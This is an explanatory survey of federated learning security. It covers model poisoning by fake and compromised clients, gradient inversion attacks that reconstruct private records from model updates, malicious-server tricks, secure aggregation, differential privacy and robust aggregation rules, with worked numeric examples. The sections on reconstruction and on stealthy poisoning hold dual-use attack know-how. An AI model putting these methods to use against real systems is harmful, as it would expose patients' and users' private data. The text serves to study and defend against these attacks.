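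They also objected to the reasoning about rare attackers. A secure system must hold up in bad cases, and a single compromised client can do great harm if the server picks it near the end of training, when few rounds remain to repair the damage. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 clients per round, the chance that it picks an attacker in the last ten rounds is about 5%. A company that trains new models every month should expect this to happen eventually.

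Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, combined the two approaches. Their attacker compromises a few real clients, uses the data on them to train an image generator, and gives the generated images to many fake clients. The fake clients can then compute false updates that look more like honest ones. Mozaffari and colleagues assumed that a botnet device costs $1 and that only one device in 100 runs the targeted app, so a compromised client with real data costs $100. They tested the attack on photographs in ten categories, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. The system had 1,000 genuine clients before the attack, and the server combined updates by taking the median of each parameter. With 20% of clients malicious, the results were:

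| Attacker's clients | Estimated cost | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

A little real data achieved almost the full effect at a fortieth of the cost. The prices are assumptions, but the ranking should hold as long as real clients cost much more than fake ones.

Both sides agree that the outcome depends on whether fake clients can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system already blocks them, and argue that a company whose service admits millions of fake accounts should fix that before it tries federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Shejwalkar paper, accept that Gboard and Siri have adequate protection. They see the danger in apps built on third-party code and in networks of cameras and routers, where device checks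 are weaker.

### Small federations, insiders and open participation

An attacker needs no fake clients to exceed 0.1% among the hospitals, because one hospital of the ten is already 10% and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. A contract deters a hospital from cheating deliberately, but it doesn't stop a criminal who has broken into the hospital's network. Verizon's figures on slow patching and stolen credentials suggest that professional maintenance often fails. The criminal would still need a reason to spoil a diagnostic model rather than steal patient records, which are easier to sell.

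An insider at the company that makes the keyboard could reach far more phones than any botnet, for example by adding malicious code to the next version of the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard this as a more plausible way to compromise 10% or more of the clients. They exclude it because such an insider could probably control the server too, and studies of malicious clients don't usually cover that case. Excluding it is reasonable in a research paper, but the company still has to plan for this attack. The SolarWinds attackers showed that outsiders can gain the same reach by altering software before its maker signs it.

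When anyone can join training over the internet, participants sign no contract and no manufacturer checks their devices. If 90 honest volunteers take part, an attacker who registers ten accounts controls 10% of the total, and can return under new names after the organisers expel them. The organisers can make this harder by requiring proof of identity or of work done, but they risk losing honest volunteers.

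Researchers still disagree about what share of malicious clients to test. *OptiGradTrust* describes up to 30% as a realistic threat. *XFED* (2026) tests 1% to 30%, with attackers who do not need to collude. Its tests include a simulation of 10,000 clients in which the server picks 1% of clients per round. *Compression Footprints* allows any share below half. A 30% share would mean three dishonest or compromised members in the hospital network, which is unlikely but conceivable, and 300,000 phones in the keyboard app.

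## Private data recovered from model updates

In the three-hospital example, hospital A's update revealed its average length of stay because the model had only one parameter. Real models have thousands to billions of parameters, so their updates can contain much more detail about the data. Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training examples from an update.

### How one neuron reveals its input

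A neural network passes data through layers of small units called neurons. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more parameter, the bias:

$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the training example, $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is the bias. Later layers turn the neurons' outputs into a prediction, whose loss is $\ell$. The neuron's error signal, $s = \partial \ell / \partial z$, is the rate at which the loss rises as $z$ rises. Changing a weight alters $z$ in proportion to the input number that it multiplies, while changing the bias alters $z$ one for one. The gradients are therefore

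$$\nabla_w \ell = s\,x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = s$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns $x$, as long as $s$ is not zero.

Suppose a patient's record consists of two measurements, $x = (2, 5)$, and the error signal is 0.3. The weight gradient is then (0.6, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, 5), the patient's exact record. The hospital sends an update rather than a gradient, but after a single training step the update is the gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate, and this factor cancels in the division.

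Clients usually train on a batch of examples and add up or average their gradients. If the batch also contains the record (4, 1), with an error signal of 0.1, the sums are:

| Record | Error signal | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 0.3 | (0.6, 1.5) | 0.3 | (2, 5) |
| (4, 1) | 0.1 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.1 | (4, 1) |
| Both together | | (1.0, 1.6) | 0.4 | (2.5, 4) |

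The server receives only the last row. The ratio (2.5, 4) blends three parts of the first record with one part of the second and matches neither patient's record. A blend can also fall outside the range of the data. If the second record's error signal were −0.1, the ratio would be (1, 7).

However, a network has many neurons, and each may respond to different records. Many networks pass each neuron's $z$ through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A record that makes a neuron's $z$ negative therefore adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. If only one record in the batch makes a neuron's $z$ positive, that neuron's ratio gives the record exactly.

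*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that uses each recovered record to find others. The server has its own copy of the model, so it can calculate what a recovered record contributed to every neuron and subtract it. In the example, if another neuron reveals (2, 5), the server subtracts (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3 from the sums. That leaves (0.4, 0.1) and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives another record, (4, 1). Before subtracting, the server checks that the candidate record would have produced the bias gradients it received, because a blend of records would fail this test.

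The server can recover private data from model updates without breaking the protocol. With 1,000 neurons, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested images from the large ImageNet photograph collection and recovered 99.7% in batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128, but only 17.5% in batches of 256. They report recovering 94% to 100% on image benchmarks in batches of up to 128, but at 128 this holds for only two of their seven image collections. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figure was below 2%.

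The attack recovers unusual examples first, because they activate neurons that few other examples activate. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61, mostly atypical ones, and stopped when no neuron was activated by exactly one unrecovered image. If the same is true of medical records, patients with rare conditions are the most exposed.

The method also requires that the first layer be fully connected, meaning each neuron receives the whole input, and that the client take only one training step. Fully connected networks are common for tables of patient data but unusual for photographs. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the passive attack on networks with random starting parameters, as in the first round of training.

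### Reconstruction by repeated guessing

Most image models begin with layers that look at small patches of the picture, so the server cannot simply divide one gradient by another to get the image. In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker looks for an input that would have produced the gradient the client sent:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; d\big(\nabla \ell(x),\, g\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

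Here $g$ is the client's gradient, $\nabla \ell(x)$ is the gradient that a guess $x$ produces, and $d$ measures the distance between them. The optional term $R(x)$ penalizes guesses that don't look like real data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker starts with random noise, computes its gradient on the shared model, and adjusts the pixels slightly to bring that gradient closer to $g$. After thousands of adjustments, the noise may turn into the client's picture.

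*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) recounts how the method developed. Zhu and colleagues' published code attacked a small, old-fashioned network. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues reconstructed larger images from deeper networks. They compared the directions of the gradients rather than their lengths, and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. According to Valadi and colleagues, later attacks match gradients in much the same way and differ mainly in what they assume about the attacker.

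The search fails when many different inputs produce almost the same gradient, which is more likely with larger batches and larger images. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error. One part of this limit grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels, so going from one image to 64 multiplies that part by eight. The proof assumes a smoother search problem than is usual for neural networks, but their experiments showed the same trend. They also found that trained models leak less than untrained ones, because a trained model's gradients are more similar across images.

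Text gives an attacker fewer possibilities to search, since every word must come from the model's vocabulary. If a keyboard model has a separate set of parameters for each input word and uses them nowhere else, only the parameters for words in the training text receive a gradient. The server can then tell which words a user typed without searching, but not their order.

### How a malicious server separates the records

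A malicious server can choose the model's parameters so that the records separate, whereas an honest server has to work with whatever blends of records the update contains. Suppose the malicious server gives two neurons the same weights, (1, 1), but sets one bias to −6 and the other to −4. The record (2, 5) adds up to 7 and activates both neurons. The record (4, 1) adds up to 5 and activates only the neuron with the bias of −4. If the server has also arranged the later layers so that each record has the same error signal at both neurons, subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's leaves only the contribution from (4, 1).

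A thousand neurons with different biases divide the possible inputs into 999 slices. If each slice contains at most one record, the server recovers the whole batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjusted the biases in a related way and recovered 98% of ImageNet images in batches of 300, compared with 12% when the server did not change the parameters.

When two records fall in the same slice, the server can divide that slice more finely in the next round. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a way to check whether a slice contains only one record. The server changes the model's last layer between rounds, which only rescales the result if the slice holds a single record but changes the proportions of a blend. The check matters most for tables, because a person can spot a bad reconstruction of a face but not a false row of numbers.

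Diana and colleagues simulated a client with 2,048 US income records. Their attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds, and in round 12 the attacker could confirm that all were correct. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with an ideal setting that a real attacker would not know. After four rounds, it had found nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell which were which. The client in these tests used all its records in a single training step each round and did not inspect the model. Hospitals take part often enough for a 12-round attack, but phones rarely do.

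*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends attacks by a malicious server to image networks in which the fully connected layer comes late. Earlier attacks often inserted an extra layer at the start, which a client could easily notice, but *ARES* changes only the network's parameters. The server first recovers the inputs to the fully connected layer, then reconstructs the image from them. Many images could produce the same inputs, so the server picks the simplest one, because natural images compress well.

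They measured the quality of the recovered images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), on a logarithmic scale in decibels. At 20 decibels the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full brightness range, and at 40 it is a hundredth. Their attack scored 105 decibels on batches of 32 ImageNet images and 42 on batches of 256. The best passive attack they tested scored 19 on batches of 32 and produced nothing recognisable on batches of 256. Their networks had only four layers, far fewer than most modern image models.

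### The dispute over feasibility

Valadi and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They tested attacks by an honest-but-curious server on five modern image classifiers, using pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. To make the attack as easy as possible within that setting, they had the client train on a single image for a single step and gave the attacker the image's label. Only one classifier, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture. When they added a second image to the batch, the reconstruction from Swin-T was almost entirely noise.

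They also attacked three object detectors, which locate things in a picture, and recovered nothing useful from normal training. To find out whether a better search might have worked, they compared small steps from random noise towards the true image with steps in random directions. In 88% to 97% of comparisons, the best of ten random steps reduced the gap between the gradients more than a step towards the true image did. An attacker who follows the gradients would therefore have little to guide the search.

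However, Valadi and colleagues used only one target image per setting. They studied only attacks that match gradients, and excluded attackers who first train a model on similar pictures. They acknowledge that common medical-imaging systems, with small networks and low-resolution scans, resemble the older designs that did leak in their tests. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

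Attackers can reconstruct a client's private images more accurately if they have similar public images. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) used such public images to train a model that cleans up noisy reconstructions. The model made reconstructions up to 46% more similar to the originals on a measure designed to match human perception. In one example, it improved images recovered from an update computed from 256 pictures.

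In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked fine-tuning, in which clients adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The clients used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves most parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. A client using LoRA sends less information, and scrambled images can match its update as well as the real image does. The researchers therefore had the server add trainable parameters that record where each patch of the image belongs. The server also had an image generator trained on similar images.

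On small photographs, the added parameters raised structural similarity from 0.34 to 0.79 when the client trained on one image, where 1 means the images are identical. The score was 0.63 with a batch of four images, and the gains were smaller with 16 and 32. The score was at most 0.24 when the client took several training steps before sending its update. Guo and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning exposed low-resolution pictures but not high-resolution ones.

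Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it announces the added parameters before training and then follows the protocol. Valadi and colleagues use the same term for a server that does not modify the model.

| Attack | What the server does | Client's model and data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Observes | Modern image classifiers, one picture | Partial recovery from one model in five |
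| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, passive | Observes | Fully connected network, 128 pictures | 94.7% recovered exactly |
| Badiya and colleagues | Adds parameters before training and uses an image generator | Fine-tuned image model, one picture | Similarity of 0.79 |
| Gong and colleagues | Alters parameters | Four-layer image network, 256 pictures | PSNR of 42 |
| Diana and colleagues | Alters parameters over several rounds | Fully connected network, 2,048 table rows | All recovered exactly |

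These results are compatible. Reconstruction works well if the server tampers with the model or if the model's first layer is fully connected. It is much harder with a modern image model, an unaltered design and several local training steps. The passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi shows that a system can be unsafe even with an honest-but-curious server. Valadi and colleagues' finding applies to a particular combination of models and attacks.

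Researchers also disagree about whether a malicious server could avoid detection. *TIGER* and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, both from 2026, exclude such servers and note that clients who audit the model might notice the server's changes. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) developed checks that clients can run to find improbable patterns in the parameters and odd behaviour of the loss and gradients during training. Their paper predates the 2026 attacks above. Diana and colleagues argue that an attacker can choose parameters that look realistic, but their threat model assumes that clients do not check.

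The ten hospitals could write and run such checks themselves, but a phone owner would depend on the keyboard app for them. The company that runs the server also writes that app.

This uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023 the data-protection authority concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model weights, and the project ended without an extension. The model used tabular data rather than images, so Valadi and colleagues' findings do not show that the concern was misplaced.

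### Membership inference

An attacker who cannot reconstruct a record may still be able to find out whether a client trained on it, which is called membership inference. The attacker must already have the record, or a good guess at it, and learns only a probable yes or no. But if a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, a yes would reveal the diagnosis.

Models often make smaller errors on examples they trained on. Suppose a model's loss is about 0.8 on comparable patients it has never seen, but 0.1 on one patient's record. An attacker would guess that the record was in the training data. The guess can be wrong, because some records are easy to predict. A server has more evidence than someone who only has the finished model, because it can also check whether training on the record would move the parameters in the same direction as a hospital's update.

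### Secure aggregation

A widely used version of secure aggregation, which Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, hides individual updates with pairwise masks. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 5, 7 and 9. A and B share the mask 4, A and C share 10, and B and C share 3.

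| Client | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 4 + 10 | 19 |
| B | 7 − 4 + 3 | 6 |
| C | 9 − 10 − 3 | −4 |
| Sum | | 21 |

The server learns that the values add up to 21, but it can't work out each value from the separate messages. In practice, the clients use a very large random mask for each parameter and modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value on its own looks like a random number.

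If C drops out before it sends anything, the masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 19 + 6 = 25 instead of 12. To allow for this, each client splits the secret behind its masks into shares and gives them to the other clients beforehand. If enough clients remain, they can send the server their shares of C's secret. The server then uses the shares to compute C's masks, 10 and 3, and subtracts them from the sum.

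But if C was only slow and its −4 arrives late, the server can add 13 to it and recover C's value, 9. Each client therefore also adds a second mask of its own. For each client, the others reveal either the secret behind its pairwise masks or its second mask, but never both.

Secure aggregation doesn't hide what the server can infer from the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C send values that total 21. If A and B tell the server their values, which add up to 12, it can work out that C sent 9. A server that simulates 999 phones can isolate the update from one real phone in the same way. In a small group, the sum can reveal individual values even without collusion. If three clients each send a value between 0 and 9 and the sum is 27, each must have sent 9.

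An honest-but-curious server can also attack the sum of the clients' updates as if it were one client's update from a larger batch. If ten hospitals each train on 32 scans, the server receives the combined gradient of all 320 scans. In the passive tests by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, recovery was already low at that batch size.

A malicious server can keep the contributions apart by sending each client different parameters. Suppose the model has three parameters, and the server makes A's data affect only the first, B's only the second and C's only the third. The clients' updates are (5, 0, 0), (0, 7, 0) and (0, 0, 9). Their sum is (5, 7, 9), which reveals each client's value to the server even though the protocol added the updates correctly.

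Gong and colleagues used this trick with their attack in a simulation of ten clients and recovered images with an average PSNR of about 52 from a combined batch of 640. The hospitals could block the trick by comparing fingerprints of the models they received, which would reveal any difference, but phones have no independent channel for that comparison. Comparing fingerprints also does not stop a server that sends the same leaky model to everyone, although the larger combined batch makes the attack harder.

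Secure aggregation does not limit what can be learned from the sum of the updates, so the finished model may still be open to membership inference. Because secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server also cannot inspect them for signs of poisoning.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the sum or the finished model. In federated learning, the usual method first limits the size of each client's update and then adds random noise. The size limit, called clipping, shrinks an update $u$ if its length exceeds a chosen maximum $C$:

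$$\bar{u} = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

With $C = 1$, the update (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An update shorter than 1 stays as it is. Clipping alone preserves most of the information because it doesn't change the update's direction. In Badiya and colleagues' tests, structural similarity was still 0.77 after clipping, while strong noise reduced it to 0.03.

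The noise must be large enough to hide the difference that one person makes. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that are the same except that one person's data is missing from $D'$, and let $M$ be the training process, including its noise. The process is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result. Delta ($\delta$) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed this limit.

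Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. If $\delta$ is zero, epsilon limits how sure the attacker can become after seeing the model:

| Epsilon | Largest ratio of probabilities | Greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and actual attacks may be much less successful, but an epsilon of 10 guarantees little privacy. Gong and colleagues added noise at that level and still recovered images with a PSNR of about 20, at which a picture can still be recognisable. Smaller values of epsilon sharply reduced the trained model's accuracy.

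Noise added to protect clients' data distorts the model less in a large federation. If each client's update has a maximum length of 1, a server might add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each parameter of the sum. Dividing by the number of clients reduces that standard deviation to 0.001 with 1,000 phones but only to 0.1 with ten hospitals, which is 100 times as much noise for the same protection.

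The calculation also depends on whom the guarantee protects. Clipping a phone's whole update protects everything its owner typed. For a hospital, the same procedure would hide the entire hospital's contribution, which is more than patients need. The hospital can instead clip each patient's gradient and add noise before sending its update. With thousands of patients per hospital, less noise remains in the average, but the privacy calculation must account for any patient with records at two hospitals.

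Privacy loss accumulates when clients take part repeatedly. By the simplest rule, ten rounds with an epsilon of 0.5 each add up to 5, though more careful accounting gives a smaller total. The epsilon for one round is therefore a poor measure of the total privacy loss for a model that took 1,000 rounds to train.

If the server adds the noise, clients have to trust it to do so, and a malicious server can leave it out. If each of 1,000 phones adds the full amount instead, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 32 rather than 1. Secure aggregation prevents the server from separating the sum into individual updates, so each phone can add noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.032, which produces a standard deviation of 1 in the sum. This also depends on honest participants. If 999 of the phones are fake and add no noise, the remaining phone is protected only by its own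 noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.032.

### How reconstruction differs from a data breach

Suppose an employee of the company that runs the hospitals' server copies one round's updates to her laptop and tries to reconstruct the scans. She doesn't need to steal a password or break into a hospital's systems. The hospitals sent the updates to her employer under a contract, and their logs record ten normal transmissions. The company might notice the copying if it monitors its staff, but she could also run the attack on the server, where it would look like any other computation.

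A hospital that sends a model update does not intend to disclose a scan, but an employee who lawfully receives the update can extract one from it. In an ordinary breach, the thief takes a file that already contains the private data. Whether the update itself counts as personal data is a legal question. Deleting the update doesn't help if the employee has already made a copy, and she can try again in five years with a better attack.

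A stolen database contains exact records, but a scan that an attacker reconstructs from model updates may be perfect, blurred or wrong. An image generator can even produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody in the hospital. Diana and colleagues' method lets an attacker certify which reconstructed records are correct, but it does not give the victim this information.

For the same reason, the hospital cannot count the stolen records. After a database theft, investigators can often tell from the logs which tables the intruder copied. After a reconstruction, the hospital knows only which patients' data it used in training. If it used 5,000 scans, the number stolen could be anywhere from zero to 5,000. The loss is also limited to what the model received as input. A model that reads scans does not need names or insurance numbers, but a keyboard model trains on typed text, which can contain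 almost anything.

The two threats can also combine when an outsider breaks into the server, an ordinary intrusion, and then uses the updates for gradient inversion. Gong and colleagues point out that even a temporary breach would give an intruder what they need to carry out the attack the researchers describe.

### The central store that federated learning removes

Without federated learning, the ten hospitals would have to copy their scans to a shared database, and a single theft from it could expose the patients of all ten. The hospitals would still need their own copies for treatment, so the database would be an eleventh target. With federated learning, a thief who breaks into one hospital gets only that hospital's scans. Stealing all the scans would require breaking into all ten hospitals or exploiting a flaw in software that all ten use.

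The keyboard company benefits even more. A central collection of what a million people typed would contain passwords, medical questions and private messages in readable form. An intruder who spends ten rounds on the federated server sees at most 10,000 updates, from about 1% of the phones, and still has to reconstruct the text. The federated server is a much poorer target for an attacker who wants many readable records quickly.

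This advantage shrinks if the server keeps individual updates. If it deletes each update after combining it with the others, a later intruder finds only the shared models. If engineers archive the updates for debugging, 1,000 rounds leave a million updates in one place, and a thief can copy them all and try to recover private data from them without time pressure.

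## Degraded training and excluded participants

An attacker who doesn't want patients' scans or users' messages may still want to stop the training or spoil its result. The crudest way is an ordinary DDoS attack on the server.

### A flood against the server

If attackers flood the keyboard company's connection with junk traffic, phones cannot download the current model or return their updates, and training stops. Users notice nothing, because each phone makes suggestions with a finished model it already holds. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that this model is different from the one in training. When the flood ends, the server can resume training from the last version it saved.

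A short DDoS attack does little harm to federated training. Google's Japanese-language keyboard model trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, or about 18 minutes per round. Most attacks Cloudflare counts end within ten minutes, so such an attack would usually delay a model like this by one round, while an online shop would lose ten minutes of sales. To delay the keyboard model by a month, attackers would have to keep the flood going for that long while the company worked on filtering it.

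Attackers can also flood a client. If they cut off one of the ten hospitals, the server must either wait for it or continue without it. Continuing keeps the training available but lets the attacker influence whose data shape the model. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker's computer sent forged messages that disconnect devices from a wireless network, and the server could finish a round even if many clients had dropped out. In one version of the test, clients held between about 1,100 and 9,700 images each, so losing one client could remove nearly nine times as much data as losing another.

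### One false update in an average

In untargeted poisoning, malicious clients send updates that make the model less accurate for everyone. Shejwalkar and colleagues classify this as an attack on availability, because ordinary users with ordinary inputs get wrong answers.

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. Nine send an update of 1 and the tenth sends −99.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined update |
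|---|---|---|
| Average | (9 × 1 − 99) / 10 | −9 |
| Median | Middle of the sorted values | 1 |
| Average with a size limit of 1 | (9 × 1 − 1) / 10 | 0.8 |

The plain average moves the model nine times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. The false update does not change the median. The size limit shrinks −99 to −1, so the attacker slows the training a little but cannot reverse it.

Changing the clients' weights doesn't repair the average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear rule tolerates even one client that may send anything. A linear rule multiplies each update $u_i$ by a fixed weight $\lambda_i$ and adds the results. If client $n$ is malicious and wants the total to be $v$, it sends

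$$u_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(v - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i u_i\right)$$

In the example every weight is 0.1. An attacker who wants a combined update of 5 sends (5 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 41, because the average of nine ones and 41 is 5. With a smaller weight, the attacker just has to send a larger number, unless the weight is zero and the server ignores the client. To make the combined update exactly $v$, the attacker must know what the other clients sent, but an attacker without that knowledge can still do damage by sending a huge number. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) made the same point about the average in the same year.

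### Robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule limits how far a minority of clients can move the result. For each parameter, the server can take the median of the clients' values, or it can use a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Norm bounding, the size limit from the example, applies to the length of the whole update.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. If there are $n$ updates and up to $f$ of them may be malicious, the server gives update $i$ the score

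$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $u_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the combined update.

Suppose five clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and −99, and the server allows for one attacker. Each update's score is then the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. For 1.0, the neighbours are 1.1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The score is 0.10 for 1.1, 0.13 for 0.8, 0.41 for 1.5, and nearly 20,000 for −99. Krum selects 1.0 because it has the lowest score. The average of the four honest updates is 1.1.

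| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Average | −18.9 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.97 |
| Norm bounding, limit of 1 | 0.56 |
| Krum | 1.0 |

Krum throws away four of the five updates, which lowers accuracy when clients' data differ. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained a model on small photographs spread unevenly over 1,000 clients, with no attackers. The model reached 86.6% accuracy with plain averaging, trimmed mean or norm bounding, 84.2% with the median, and 46.9% with Krum. Adopting Krum in that system would reduce accuracy more than most attackers could. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the best-scoring updates, reached 86.2%. Both versions compare every pair of updates, which takes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 phones, while norm bounding checks each update once.

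None of these rules helps once attackers are in the majority. *Power to the Clients* (2025) tested "dictator" clients, which send updates designed to erase every other client's contribution. A size limit stopped a single dictator but failed when dictators outnumbered honest clients. For example, if six of ten clients send −1 and four send 1, the average is −0.2, the median is −1, and no update exceeds a size limit of 1.

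### Honest outliers and careful attackers

Suppose nine of the ten hospitals treat adults and send updates between 0.9 and 1.1. The tenth is a children's hospital, and it sends 5 because its scans look different. A trimmed mean discards this update, the median barely changes in response to it, and Krum never selects it. The finished model may then work badly for children even though nobody attacked it. If the server makes an exception for the children's hospital, it must also accept a 5 from an attacker.

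Attackers can hide in the variation among honest clients' updates. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes one such method, called A Little Is Enough. The malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates, then submit updates slightly to one side of the mean. They aim to leave enough honest clients further out that those clients and the malicious ones together form a majority.

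Suppose four of ten hospitals are malicious. To form a majority of six, they need two of the six honest hospitals to send updates further from the mean than their own. If honest updates follow a normal distribution, a third of them lie more than 0.43 standard deviations below the mean, so the attackers can safely shift their updates down by that much. With only two malicious hospitals, the attackers would need four of the eight honest ones, which is half, and the safe shift would be zero. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, the safe shift is about 1.4 standard deviations.

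In the mimic attack, which the same benchmark includes, malicious clients copy one honest client's update instead of inventing values. If three hospitals copy the children's hospital, its patients count four times, and every update the server receives could have come from an honest hospital.

A third method works best late in training, when honest updates are small. Many robust rules guarantee only that the result lies within a certain distance of the honest average. If that average is 0.1 and the guaranteed distance is 0.3, the result may be −0.2, which moves the model in the wrong direction even though the guarantee holds.

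### The case that simple limits are enough

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that these attacks matter little in large systems of phones. Their main test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, divided among 34,000 simulated clients. The server picked 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. Attackers who poisoned data mislabeled their examples. Those who poisoned the model trained it to increase its loss, then scaled the resulting update so that the server's rule would accept it.

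According to the paper's introduction, accuracy with plain averaging fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients had poisoned data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% sent poisoned updates (model poisoning). In the results section, data poisoning did more damage than model poisoning, the reverse of the introduction. For the same shares of clients, accuracy started at 82.3% and fell by about five points with data poisoning and about two with model poisoning.

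Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, not its final accuracy. At 0.01%, only three of the 34,000 clients are malicious, and the server picks one of them in about two of the 500 rounds. But against plain averaging, the attackers multiply their update by an enormous number, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that one such update is enough to ruin the model. A model that reached 73.4% and then collapsed would still score 73.4%. A company would keep that accuracy only if it noticed the collapse and went back to an earlier version.

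This objection is much weaker once the server limits the size of updates. With norm bounding, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two rules. Limiting how many examples each client may contribute was enough to stop most data poisoning. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites a separate study that also found false labels often ineffective because averaging dilutes them. However, the review warns that differences between clients' data make poisoning harder to detect.

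In their tests of federated learning between institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues used only false data supplied by a small share of patients or customers. This data had no effect, even with plain averaging. They did not test a hospital that sends false updates, because they considered it too unlikely. They argue that a data thief can copy records and leave, but someone who poisons a model must stay inside the organisation's systems for much of the training.

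### The 2025 benchmark and later attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested 2,040 combinations of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two image collections, two ways of training, and similar or differing client data. All clients took part in every round. When the researchers varied the share of malicious clients, they used 10%, 20% and 48% of 50 clients. Even the lowest share is 1,000 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning on phones, so the benchmark has little relevance to Gboard and more to the ten hospitals.

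The accuracies below are averages over the model-poisoning attacks. They are for a model that recognises handwritten digits, trained by clients that each compute one gradient per round. Without an attack, accuracy averaged across all the defences was 97% when clients had similar data and 94% when their data differed.

| Rule | Similar data | Differing data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% |
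| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| Norm bounding | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Krum and trimmed mean, two of the best-known defences, did no better than the plain average. The median worked well until clients' data differed. Norm bounding helped whether or not the data differed, but still left a large loss. The claim that a simple limit is enough against a few bad phones among thousands therefore does not extend to a small group with several bad members. Some of the crudest attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the direction of an honest update, did the most damage overall. Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no robust defence exists when clients' data differ.

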